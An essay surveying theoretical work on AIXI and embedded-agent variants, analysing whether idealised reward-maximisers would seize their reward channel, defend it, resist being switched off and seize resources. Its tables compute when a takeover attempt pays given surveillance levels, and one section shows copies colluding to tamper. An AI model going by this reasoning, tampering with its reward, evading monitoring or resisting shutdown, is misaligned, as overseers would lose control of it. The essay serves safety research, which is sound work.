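Leike and Hutter attribute AIXI's trouble to a lack of time. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting reward before it has explored enough to lose the biases of its prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 thesis, confirms that no positive prior produces enough exploration by itself. Theorists have therefore designed agents that explore more than they would if they only maximised expected reward.

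Lattimore and Hutter define two standards for such agents. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent acts optimally in the limit in every environment of a given class. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent does so on average, so it may keep making serious mistakes if they become rare. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, whatever computable discounting rule is used, no deterministic agent can meet the strong standard in all computable environments, and that under some rules none can meet even the weak one. Inq, the agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), meets the strong standard if its horizon is bounded. It decides at random when to explore, and explores more often when it expects to learn more.

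Thompson sampling can lead an agent to try an action that it expects to be disastrous. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its weight, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Suppose the "hell" hypothesis, that the agent gets no reward after tampering, has 99 per cent of the weight, and programs in which tampering pays have the other 1 per cent. The agent then has about a 1 per cent chance of tampering in each stretch, and a 63 per cent chance of having tampered at least once in the first hundred. If the hell hypothesis is false, the first reward after tampering refutes it.

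Inq explores like the knowledge-seeking agent. In an interview with MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau said that such an agent faces no dilemma between exploring and earning reward because exploring is its goal. Ring and Orseau recommended this agent because it had no lasting use for the delusion box, but it might well try an unfamiliar box once to see what it does. Inq uses what it learns from exploring to maximise reward, so its exploration could lead it to the box, and its reward-maximising part would then keep using it.

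Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that agents with these guarantees try everything. If an agent means to try some action only nine times, there is a computable world that matches the true one so far but pays the maximum reward forever once the action has been tried ten times. An agent that has to do well in every computable world can't ignore that one, so it can't stop at nine tries or any other number. If each try has at least some fixed chance of causing an event while the event remains possible, the event eventually happens or becomes impossible. With a 1 per cent chance per try, the chance of avoiding the event through 500 tries is below 1 per cent.

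The theorem is meant to apply to the agent's own destruction. It implies that such an agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it has lost any real opportunity to destroy itself. The theorem applies equally to the event "the agent takes control of its reward channel", so the agent either takes control or loses the chance to. It might lose the chance because engineers closed off the channel or because it had already wrecked itself. If each burst of exploration has a 1 per cent chance of gaining control and a 3 per cent chance of wrecking the agent, the agent gains control before wrecking itself about a quarter of the time.

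The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true world leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Successfully seizing the reward would be such a course, so the assumption excludes the outcome in dispute. Cohen, Catt and Hutter add that the result holds without this assumption for existing agents of this kind, because they keep exploring anyway. Such an agent, while holding its reward at the maximum, would still occasionally stop doing so to try something else, which would give people chances to take back the reward channel. These chances would become rarer over time.

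Cohen, Catt and Hutter think AIXI behaves reasonably when it decides that further exploration isn't worth the risk, just as one of them never tested his childhood idea that he might fly by jumping from high enough. Their own agent, Mentee, explores only through a mentor, as BoMAI does, but plans over a longer horizon. If the mentor never touches the reward cable, Mentee's exploration won't include tampering. But when it isn't exploring, Mentee maximises expected reward over its mixture, so it would still press the key if watching the trainer had convinced it that doing so would increase its reward.

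### Theorem, typical prior or competent agent

AIXI's definition implies only that it tampers if its mixture gives tampering the highest expected total reward. On a dogmatic machine built around honest work, AIXI never tampers as long as it expects more than ε from working, so the claim that AIXI seizes its reward is not a theorem.

The claim that the agent would discover that it can control its reward is plausible for typical priors, but unproved. The LessWrong post suggests that an ordinary programming language would avoid the trouble with hell, but concedes that nobody knows. If that is right, a feared penalty with no physical cause stays improbable, and an agent that has watched its trainers for long enough will probably learn what the key does. But the claim has to refer to the prior. One reader illustrated this with two theories of physics and an experiment that would destroy the universe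 if the first were true. Whether to run the experiment depends on how probable the first theory is, and no general rule about how much to explore can replace that probability.

The version of the argument that survives Orseau's theorem and the dogmatic prior is the 2022 one by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, which assumes a competent agent, meaning one that forms hypotheses at least as well as people do. A dogmatic AIXI considers every computable hypothesis but is not competent in this sense, because no sensible person would be 99 per cent sure that the first departure from routine brings ruin. Competence therefore requires reasonable weights on the hypotheses as well as a complete list of them, and AIXI's definition guarantees only the list.

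## From controlling the reward to seizing resources

A competent agent that has learned what the reward key does will press it if it expects to get away with it. This establishes only the preference step of the reward-seizure claim. Holding down a key takes few resources, so preferring a reward of 1 to a reward of 0.8 does not by itself give the agent a reason to seize an army or a power station. For the defence step, the agent must also expect that someone or something may take the reward away, and that it can reduce that risk.

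### The survival agent

The delusion box gives an agent no such reason, because the agents that use it are immortal and the box never breaks. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau remove the immortality by putting the agent's program inside the environment, where other things can read and rewrite it. Only the infinitely fast computer that runs the program is outside. At each step the agent now chooses a program for the box, an ordinary action, and the next version of its own code.

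They then define a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. Their sixth statement is that the best possible reward-maximiser with a delusion box is equivalent to the best possible survival agent. They argue for this in a special case where only two programs can ever run, the original agent and a "simpleton" that repeats a single action for ever and makes the box output 0. The original keeps its reward at 1 while it runs, and the reward is 0 once the simpleton has replaced it. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, so both agents rank every plan the same way.

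The result depends on there being only two programs. Suppose a third program held the box at 1 and did nothing else. If someone installed it, the survival agent would lose all its later score, but the reward-maximiser would lose nothing, because it values its code only as a means of keeping the reward coming. In principle, operators could get the reward-maximiser to accept the passive program by promising to leave the box alone, though it would agree only if it trusted the promise more than its own ability to guard the box.

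The special case also lets the agent see everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward, while the box alters only the reward that counts. The agent can therefore use the box without losing information about approaching danger. The prediction-seeking agent has to overwrite its observations, and Ring and Orseau call its position a "cruel dilemma", because it must look at the world to live longer, but looking leads to prediction errors. They expect the goal-seeking agent either to pursue its goal honestly or to find a safe state first and use the box there. It might reach a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, but only eliminating threats resembles the seizure that Yudkowsky predicted.

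Finally, the statement is about an agent that already knows its environment, whereas a learning agent must find out what threatens its code. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that the learning agent will behave similarly, but their fifth statement gives some reason for doubt. In their example, action 1 is harmless, while action 0 makes the environment delete the agent's program for one step and then restore it. After enough deletions, a learning survival agent never chooses action 0 again, even if the action has since become harmless. Such an agent could spend its whole life repeating one safe action, like the familiar wireheader that sits still. But if it had already learned to bar the door when it stopped exploring, it would go on barring it.

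### What a safer reward is worth

Suppose the agent receives 1 per step while it controls the reward channel, and at the start of each step it has a probability p of losing the channel for good. Over N steps it can expect a total of

$$V(p,N)=\sum_{t=1}^{N}(1-p)^t=\frac{(1-p)\,\bigl[1-(1-p)^N\bigr]}{p}$$

A precaution that cuts p from 0.001 to 0.0001 has a very different value for agents with different horizons.

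| Steps left (N) | Expected total at p = 0.001 | Expected total at p = 0.0001 | Value of the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.95 | 9.99 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 952 | 320 |
| 10,000 | 999 | 6,321 | 5,322 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 9,999 | 9,000 |

With ten steps left, the agent would not give up a tenth of one step's reward for the precaution, but with 10,000 left it would give up more than half of all the reward it could collect.

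The total in the second column stops growing at 999, however long the horizon. An agent that can expect to keep its channel for only about a thousand steps gains almost nothing from a horizon of a million. Hutter uses the same fact in discussing how to choose a horizon. He suggests that if an agent survives each cycle with a fixed probability, later rewards should be discounted by that probability, which itself sets a time scale. So a long horizon makes a difference only if the agent is already fairly safe, and a successful precaution lengthens the future that the next precaution would protect.

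With a fixed horizon, the gains eventually shrink. If 10,000 steps remain, a further tenfold cut in the risk, to 1 in 100,000, is worth 3,195. The next three tenfold cuts are worth 434, 45 and 4.5. The gains never reach zero, so an agent that could keep cutting the risk without giving anything up would always do so.

### Whether resources reduce the risk

The arithmetic leaves open how the agent could lower the risk, so to get from defending a signal to seizing resources, the argument needs the further premise that energy, machines or territory would make the reward safer. Taping down the cable would be enough if the only danger were a cleaner tripping over it. If the operators might take back the channel, the agent would need enough power to stop them, and gathering that power may itself alert them.

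Suppose the agent is holding its reward at 1 without anyone noticing, and 10,000 steps remain. It can stay quiet, or it can try to seize enough power to remove any danger of losing the reward. It collects 10,000 if the attempt succeeds and nothing more if it fails. Trying is the better plan when the chance of success is greater than the total reward it expects from staying quiet, divided by 10,000.

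| Risk per step if it stays quiet | Expected total if it stays quiet | Chance of success that makes seizure worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 999 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 6,321 | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 9,516 | 95% |
| 0.000001 | 9,950 | 99.5% |

An agent that expects people to catch it soon has little to lose, so it will gamble on a takeover that would probably fail. But if people are likely to leave it alone, it will attempt a takeover only when it is nearly certain to win. Close surveillance therefore discourages an honest agent from testing the camera with a sheet of paper, but makes a desperate takeover attempt more attractive to an agent that has already tampered.

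Cohen's sixth assumption, that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat less capable ones, supplies the missing probability that seizure succeeds. If success is almost certain, seizure is the better plan in nearly every row of the table. The table has no row for an agent that would be perfectly safe without seizing power, and such an agent would have nothing to gain by doing so.

### Hutter's comparison with hard drugs

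Hutter's prediction that AIXI would probably resist hacking its reward comes from a passage about robots with bodies. He worries that a robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty, then stop before it has learned to recharge and get no reward from then on. Animals avoid this through reflexes, a protected childhood, and an internal reward tied to the condition of their organs. His example for hacking is also a robot with a body, whose "reward structure serves a survival function" and which has no human teacher to manipulate. The prediction is therefore narrower than it seems when someone quotes only his comparison with drugs.

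Suppose a robot's reward depends on its battery gauge, and recharging without tampering earns it 0.8 per step, or 8,000 over 10,000 steps. If it rigs the gauge to read full and never recharges, it gets 1 per step for perhaps 500 steps before its battery runs out. Hutter is right that this second plan is worse. But the robot could also rig the reward, keep an accurate gauge for its own use and go on recharging, which would earn it 10,000. The University of Oxford's article on Cohen's research points out that short-circuiting its reward need not impair an agent's thinking the way heroin impairs an addict's.

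Hutter's worry about human teachers was that any intelligence superior to humans could manipulate them. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) traces this worry to Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI and applies it to one of Hibbard's own proposals, in which an agent learns what people value and tries to bring it about. If the agent scores each future by the values people would hold in that future, it has a reason to change people to make them easier to please. Hibbard's correction is to score every future by the values people hold now. Without a similar correction, a reward-maximiser has a reason to control the people who judge it.

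By 2012, Hutter was less definite about hacking. In his survey *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he imagines a humanoid robot like Honda's ASIMO with an AIXI brain, released into society. He asks whether it would take drugs, meaning hack its reward system, and answers "Likely no, since long-term reward would be small (death)", but adds a pointer to Ring and Orseau's paper on the delusion box. The behaviours he lists also include manipulating or threatening a teacher to get more reward. His essay *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) asks the drugs question again, among others that he considers mostly open. Ten years later, he co-authored a paper with Cohen arguing that an advanced agent would have an incentive to intervene in its own reward.

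His 2012 answer depends on the parenthesis "(death)". Hacking is a bad plan if it kills the agent and death has a low value for the agent. Whether that value is low depends on a detail of the reward scale.

### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, treat the weight lost to programs that stop printing as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. If the probabilities of all the possible next percepts add up to 0.97, the agent gives itself a 3 per cent chance of dying at that step. They prove that an agent maximising expected reward behaves exactly as if death were a state it could never leave, with a reward of 0 at every step.

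That value is 0 because missing percepts add nothing to a sum, not because anyone chose it. It stays at 0 when the designers shift the other rewards. Subtracting the same amount from every reward ordinarily makes no difference to what a reinforcement learner does, but here it can reverse the choice.

| Reward scale | Carry on for 100 steps | Die now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1, average 0.4 | 40 | 0 | Carry on |
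| −1 to 0, average −0.6 | −60 | 0 | Die |

Martin and colleagues prove that, if no reward is negative, an agent that knows its true environment avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, provided some other action has a positive value. They also prove that, if every reward is negative, the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Designers can stop a shift in rewards from reversing the agent's behaviour by adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward by the same amount.

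The usual AIXI receives rewards between 0 and 1, so death is as bad for it as the worst possible life. This gives it a reason to keep itself running, even though nobody wrote that into its goal. That supports the defence step only weakly, because the theorem concerns certain and immediate death, and an agent needs no resources to avoid walking off a cliff. The formal agent is also indifferent between switching off and running for ever on a reward of 0. If its operators permanently cut its reward, it would not resist being unplugged unless it saw some chance of getting the reward back.

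Martin and colleagues suggest using a negative reward scale as a tripwire. If every moment of existence lowered an agent's total reward, the agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself into a superintelligence. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and that giving it a safe means of self-destruction is a hard design problem. Reward seizure adds a further complication, because an agent that controlled a channel running from −1 to 0 could hold its reward at 0, which is worth as much to it as being dead. The agent would destroy itself or take over the channel, depending on which was quicker and more certain.

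They also prove that if AIXI keeps surviving, its estimated chance of dying from the actions it actually takes falls to zero in the limit. Each time the agent survives a step that might have killed it, the evidence favours a safe world over an otherwise identical risky one. Suppose it starts with equal weight on a safe world and a world with a 1 per cent chance of death at every step, and is in fact in the risky one. If it survives 100 steps, its probability for the risky world falls to about 27 per cent. After 1,000 steps it is about 4 in 100,000, although the next step is as dangerous as the first. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky world, and the agent can't learn from that.

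The agent can still believe that other actions are deadly. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that never jumps off a cliff never gathers evidence that jumping is safe, so Martin and colleagues distinguish learning that it will live for ever from learning that it is immortal. On its chosen path, however, the agent sees less and less reason to protect itself from sudden death, which adds to the neglect caused by the anvil problem. By contrast, it can learn about threats to its reward that it survives. If the trainer disconnects the wire for an hour and then reconnects it, the agent sees its reward vanish and return, and it can learn how often this happens and who does it. AIXI would therefore guard mainly against threats to the wire, where a precaution has a visible benefit.

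### Competition for energy

In the University of Oxford article, Cohen says that an agent trying to control its input could, and always would, use any extra energy to build "an ever-more-secure fortress" around its sensors. It would use an extraordinary amount of energy to protect them from even the remote chance of a comet strike. He and his colleagues conclude that, if the two assumptions about power hold, the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for uses such as growing food.

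One of the hosts of Hear This Idea suggested that the agent could manage with fewer resources, by sealing off its room and showing the camera its pieces of paper. "But what if a comet comes?" Cohen replied. If the agent can raise the probability of a maximal reward over the next million years from 1 − 10<sup>−6</sup> to 1 − 10<sup>−7</sup>, it will pick the actions that do so.

The improvement removes a risk of only nine in ten million, but if a disaster would on average come halfway through the period, it saves the agent about 0.45 years of expected reward, or more than five months. For an agent that looked only ten years ahead, the same reduction in risk would save less than two and a half minutes. The episodic agent BoMAI would gain nothing, because its last reward arrives before anyone opens the door.

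An agent also gives up less by protecting its reward after seizing it than before. An agent that works for its reward has to interrupt that work to build a fortress. Once the paper is in front of the camera, the reward arrives whatever the agent does with its time, so even a tiny reduction in risk is better than idleness. Cohen remarks that people have an intuitive sense that spending energy is bad, and that it's unclear how to build this into an agent. Subtracting an energy penalty from the reward would not help, because the camera would still record a "1".

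The agent still faces risk. The same host asked why an agent able to build a comet defence would not simply alter its code. Cohen answered that once it is all but certain of maximal reward for ever, "doing things that have never been done before" becomes less attractive, much as sensible people don't operate on their own brains. The host was unpersuaded, since changing a line of code seems far easier than taking over the world. Cohen's answer also counts against his larger conclusion, because no one has built a comet shield or won anything like a war against all of humanity either. If the shield project carried a one-in-a-million chance of losing the channel at the outset, the expected loss would be a year of reward, more than twice what the shield would save.

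So "always" is too strong. An agent that is already nearly safe will gather more resources only if gathering them is safer still. Cohen assumes this for a large enough gap in ability (his sixth assumption), and he told the podcast that the possibility of such a takeover is also an assumption (his fifth). The argument is strongest at the beginning, when people know where the camera is and can reach it, because the agent then faces a large risk that gaining power over them would remove.

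Once people can no longer reach the camera, they matter to the agent only because they use energy that could go into the fortress. Taking the last of that energy might add a millionth of a step's reward to the agent's expected total. AIXI's equation has no term for the value of leaving them any, so the agent would hold back only if taking the energy were riskier than letting them keep it.

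## Versions of AIXI that are part of their own world

An agent that builds a fortress around its camera also needs the computer behind the camera to keep running. AIXI would protect that computer only by accident, because none of its hypotheses includes damage to its own reasoning. Hutter and other theorists have since defined agents that keep much of AIXI's mathematics but are, to different degrees, part of the world they act on. If AIXI would seize its reward only because it is not part of its world, these agents should have no reason to seize theirs.

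Whether versions of AIXI that are part of their own world seize their reward depends on whether reward still arrives as a percept, whether the agent still maximises the expected sum of its rewards, and whether it can represent damage to itself.

### Reflective oracles

AIXI can't have an accurate hypothesis about a world that contains a second AIXI, because its hypotheses are programs and no program can compute what AIXI will do. Adding the second agent to its hypotheses doesn't help, because an agent with more hypotheses makes different choices, which would then need to be added too. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. An agent can learn to predict others only if it gives some weight, however small, to what they actually do.

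*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) solves the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. A program can use it to check, for example, whether another program will print a 1 with a probability above 0.5. If a program queries the oracle about itself in this way and prints a 1 only if the answer is no, any fixed answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering yes half the time at random. The program then prints a 1 exactly half the time, and the rules allow any answer when the true probability equals the number in the question.

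The agent uses the oracle to choose between two actions, α and β. Leike and colleagues construct a program that prints a 1 with probability (V<sub>α</sub> − V<sub>β</sub> + 1)/2, where V<sub>α</sub> and V<sub>β</sub> are the actions' expected rewards. If these are 0.7 and 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle must answer that it is above 0.5, and the agent takes α. If the expected rewards are equal, the oracle may give either answer. A program with access to the oracle can therefore compute the agent's choices. The agent's hypotheses are also such programs, so they include worlds containing agents as capable as itself.

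The version of AIXI with a reflective oracle still receives reward as a percept and maximises the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Its own actions are still inputs to every hypothesis, so it has the anvil problem too. It can model a machine of its own design being crushed, but not its own reasoning coming to an end. It is even less able than AIXI to represent its own death. The oracle fills in a percept wherever a program would have stopped printing, so none of the agent's hypotheses has the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as death. The agent also loses AIXI's defence against Christiano's spectator hypothesis, because a program with a reflective oracle can compute the agent's choices.

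The oracle is useful for studying groups of agents, such as Cohen's guards, who might accept a stronger agent's offer to secure everybody's reward. Leike and colleagues prove that if the agents know how their environment works, their best policies form a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing its own plan alone. This can fail if the agents have to learn about the environment. In one example, two agents each show one side of a penny. The first wins if the sides match and the second wins if they differ, but neither knows the rules. With dogmatic priors, the first can go on playing heads, heads, tails while the second always plays heads. The second then wins a third of the time, though it could win every time by playing tails, tails, heads. Agents that use Thompson sampling do approach an equilibrium. But an equilibrium does not protect anyone's reward channel, because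 joint seizure is itself an equilibrium if every guard's best reply to the others is to join in.

Wyeth and Hutter consider the reflective oracle approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, partly because one such oracle is limit computable. A computer can keep revising its guesses at the oracle's answers until they are correct, though it never knows which guess is final. The agent still requires unlimited computing power.

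### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans all its future actions before it takes the next one. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent, Self-AIXI, that predicts its later actions instead. Self-AIXI has two mixtures, one over environments and one over the policies it might be following. At each step it works out how much reward would follow each available action if it then behaved as the second mixture predicts, and takes the best one. It adds that action to the evidence about its own policy, so over time it learns to predict its own improvements. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

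Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward converges to AIXI's, given two main assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's own policy belongs to its second mixture. They left the construction of such a mixture to later work, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs one with reflective oracles. The second is a technical condition called "sensible off-policy", which limits how badly the agent can misjudge actions it doesn't take. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) objects that assuming this essentially assumes the conclusion. His example is an agent that wants to reach another island and swims very well. Its best plan is to jump in and swim, but it isn't sure that it would swim rather than sink after jumping, so it may never jump and find out.

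The same doubt could deter an agent from a seizure that takes several steps. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, and the agent could disable an alarm and then cover the camera. If it finishes, it gets 1 per step, but if it stops halfway, the operators notice and it gets nothing. AIXI compares 1 with 0.6 and begins. Self-AIXI begins only if it thinks it has more than a 60 per cent chance of finishing. This is weak protection, because an agent that has completed hundreds of long plans in its ordinary work will probably expect to complete this one.

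If both assumptions hold, the convergence theorem limits how long Self-AIXI can forgo seizing its reward. Suppose it keeps encountering situations in which AIXI would expect a reward of 1 per step from seizure and 0.6 from honest work. Self-AIXI can't keep choosing honest work, because the gap between its expected reward and AIXI's must shrink to zero. This is the closest any of these results comes to a theorem about reward seizure, and it depends on AIXI preferring seizure.

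*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) reports a proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's performance under suitable conditions. It argues that curiosity, as well as reward maximisation, leads to power-seeking, meaning reaching and keeping states with many options. If so, removing the reward would not remove the power-seeking. This is different from the claim that agents seize their reward, because an agent can keep its options open without touching its reward channel.

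### Joint AIXI and the reward button

Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter defined in 2025, uses a single mixture to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Each hypothesis has to explain the agent's actions by the same rules as everything else, so those actions become evidence about which hypothesis is true.

This can distort what the agent learns about reward. Suppose the reward always equals the action, which is either 0 or 1. Hypothesis A has this rule right but treats the actions as coin tosses. Hypothesis B predicts every action correctly but gives the reward only a 90% chance of matching the action. Over ten cycles, A's weight falls to 1/1,024 of its starting value and B's to about 0.35. If they started equal, B now has about 350 times A's weight, although A is right about the reward. AIXI's mixture doesn't have to predict actions, so there A would have nearly three times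 B's weight.

A third hypothesis that got both parts right would eventually overtake B, provided that some program could produce the actions. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the error can be permanent when no program can. In the environment where the reward copies the action, there is a sequence of actions for which the total probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the actual rewards shrinks to zero, while the corresponding probability in AIXI's mixture stays above a fixed positive number.

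This environment is the simplest possible reward button. Action 1 presses it and action 0 leaves it alone. Joint AIXI can therefore fail at the knowledge step of the reward-seizure claim even here. However, the theorem assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

The failure also depends on the mixture losing probability to programs that stop printing. If the agent rescales its predictions at each step so that they add up to 1, the normalised mixture learns to predict every deterministic environment, however the actions are chosen. It would then learn what the button does along whatever path it takes. Wyeth and Hutter think this result is unlikely to extend to environments with chance events, but leave the question open.

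### An agent that expects to malfunction

Wyeth's *Unbounded Embedded Agency* combines these ideas in an agent he calls self-reflective AIXI. It uses a joint mixture over programs with a reflective oracle, and it plans one step at a time, as Self-AIXI does. He illustrates its advantage with a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its processor and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

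Suppose cleaning a radioactive room is worth 10 if the robot stays in control and nothing if it doesn't, while cleaning a safe room is worth 3. If the robot has lost control on nine visits out of ten, self-reflective AIXI values the radioactive room at about 1 and cleans the safe one. It learns this from its own record, so engineers don't have to give it a special rule about its processor.

Wyeth also shows that when both mixtures consist of oracle programs, a joint mixture and Self-AIXI's pair of mixtures differ by at most a constant factor. Self-AIXI can therefore roughly learn that it is part of its world, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't. He tried to prove that an agent will perform nearly as well as possible if it is almost certain it will keep choosing well. He has since marked the proof as broken, so it is still unclear when such an agent would act like AIXI.

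### Hypotheses about whole universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a Google paper that Hutter co-wrote, describes a similar agent. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a universe, a single model that generates both its actions and its percepts and may contain other agents. Reward is still part of the percept, and the agent maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. To let such agents predict one another consistently, the paper uses either reflective oracles or a device it introduces, the reflective universal inductor.

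They prove that a simplicity prior always leads the agent to expect some similarity between itself and its environment, because universes with similar agents in them take fewer bits to describe. The agent therefore treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. This can lead two copies to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

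The same reasoning could help agents tamper together. Suppose two copies guard each other's reward channels, and each earns 0.6 per step by working honestly. If both tamper, each gets 1, but if only one tampers, the other reports it and the tamperer gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as an independent coin toss expects 0.5 from tampering, so it keeps working honestly. An agent that is 90 per cent sure its copy will make the same choice expects 0.9, so it tampers. Having copies of an agent guard one another may therefore be less safe than using guards with different designs.

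The agent's hypotheses can include damage to itself, but its full planning method handles that damage badly. To find the best plan, Meulemans and colleagues replace the actions that the mixture predicts with the actions in the plan. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that an anvil would paralyse it, and it considers dropping the anvil on itself and then going back to work. It never goes back to work in the universes where it is paralysed, so going back to work counts as evidence that the anvil was harmless. The agent therefore values the plan as though the anvil were certain to be harmless. Joint AIXI plans the same way. An agent that planned one step at a time would predict that it would probably do nothing after the impact, so it would leave the anvil alone.

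This follows from the definitions, though neither paper presents it as a theorem. It agrees with Wyeth's remark that an agent that plans ahead in this way can't reason about interference with its own actions. Meulemans and colleagues also define planners that look only a fixed number of steps ahead. If such a planner relies on predictions of its own behaviour beyond those steps, it should take later damage into account.

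### Goals that are not inputs

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) had already put the whole agent into the world. In the first stage of its design, the environment holds the agent's code and memory and can rewrite both, but an outside computer still runs the code. At each step the agent proposes its next version, and the environment determines which version runs.

Because the environment can also read the agent's code, for any reinforcement learner there is an environment that gives it no reward and gives every other agent a reward of 1. Operators could also read the code and, as a deterrent, withhold reward from any program in which they found a plan to seize the reward. Ring and Orseau's delusion box had ruled this out by hiding the agent's program from the judge.

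In the second stage, the environment runs the agent as well. The value of a history of agent states π is then

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here ρ is the probability that the world turns the agent's past states into the next state π<sub>t</sub>, u is a utility function that scores the states so far, and γ<sub>t</sub> is the weight of step t. The formula contains no actions, percepts or maximum. The only maximisation is in the programmers' choice of the agent's first program, which may be no longer than a fixed number of bits. That program need not contain any representation of u.

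Orseau and Ring give an example set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Part of the agent is a pattern called its heart, and u is 1 for as long as the heart is intact. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy it. The best first program is the one expected to keep the heart intact for the most steps, perhaps by learning to avoid gliders. This agent is like the survival agent, except that its computer can also break.

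Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight" into ρ, the universe itself. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard objects that their framework assumes nothing about the agent's observations and so gives no way of working ρ out. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful for understanding intelligence. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) reports that Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares found a problem with agents that treat their future selves as an ordinary part of the world. In one model based on formal logic, a naive agent of this kind can reason its way into putting off an important task for ever. Orseau and Ring avoid the question of how an agent should reason about itself, because they rank programs only by their results.

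Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, proposed in 2021, departs even further from AIXI. An infra-Bayesian agent works with sets of probability distributions and judges a plan by the worst distribution in the set. In the physicalist version, hypotheses describe the universe, including which computations it runs, from no particular point of view. The agent's own program is one of those computations. The agent's goal depends on which computations the universe runs and what they output, so it is not a function of percepts. Wyeth finds the approach more promising the more he studies it, but he suspects it will be hard to show that it describes a superintelligence, which might have found better algorithms than the approach's theorists did.

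| Version | Is reward a percept? | Does the agent maximise its expected sum? | Can it represent damage to itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Yes | Yes | Only to its sensors, wires and other parts outside its reasoning |
| AIXI with a reflective oracle | Yes | Yes | As for AIXI, though it can also model damage to a machine like itself |
| Self-AIXI | Yes | One step at a time, using a prediction of its later actions | Partly, as a change in how it behaves |
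| Joint AIXI | Yes | Yes | In its hypotheses, but its plans assume that it stays in control |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Yes | One step at a time | Yes |
| Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence | Yes | Yes | In its hypotheses, but its full plans assume that it stays in control |
| Space-time embedded intelligence | Not unless u reads a reward register | No, the programmers choose the program with the highest expected utility | Yes, and the environment can destroy it |
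| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | No | No, it plans for the worst case | Yes, as a universe that stops running its program |

### What changes when the agent can protect its hardware

These authors prove theorems about prediction, equilibrium and convergence to AIXI, but none proves that an embedded agent will or won't seize its reward. Any conclusion about seizure is inferred from the definitions, and it applies to ideal agents, since the versions closest to AIXI still assume unlimited computing power. Wyeth sees a risk of constructing a "theory of nothing", because every agent inside a computationally limited universe must be limited too.

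The first six versions in the table still receive reward as a percept and choose actions by its expected total, so making the agent part of its world doesn't change its goal. If such an agent knows that it can expect more reward from controlling the reward channel than from doing its task, it has the same reason as AIXI to seize the channel.

An agent that understands damage can be easier to deter than AIXI, because it takes a threat to smash its processor into account.

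Once such an agent controls its reward, however, it has reason to protect its computer as well as the wire. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step with 10,000 steps left. At each step there is a 0.0001 chance that someone cuts the wire and a 0.0009 chance that someone switches off the computer. AIXI counts only the first risk, so it expects a total reward of 6,321 without a takeover and attempts one only if its chance of success is above 63 per cent. An agent that counts both risks expects about 999 and attempts a takeover if its chance of success is above 10 per cent.

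An honest agent can also have a reason to protect itself. If it earns 0.6 per step by working and faces the same risk of being switched off, its expected total reward is about 666, compared with 6,000 without that risk. A self-reflective AIXI that has never touched its reward channel would gain by making itself hard to switch off. For such an agent, the defence step of the reward-seizure claim does not depend on the other three.

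The incentive therefore persists, and it probably grows for a capable agent with a long horizon. It may shrink for an agent that people can still easily switch off, because those people now pose a threat to it.

### What remains when there is no reward to seize

In Orseau and Ring's final version, the utility function u is part of the definition of value and has no physical location. As with Hibbard's model-based goals, the agent gains nothing by covering a camera unless u takes the camera into account, and the preference step doesn't apply because there is no reward signal. The same is true of Kosoy's agent.

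The programmers could still choose a u that counts the steps on which a certain register contains a 1. The best first program would then seize that register, and would defend its own hardware as long as doing so helped keep the 1 in place.

Other goals could lead an agent to seize more resources. Orseau and Ring suggest that the goal u might be to maximise the number of live cells in the entire environment. An agent with that goal can use extra space even when nothing threatens it, unlike a reward-maximiser that already receives the maximum reward.

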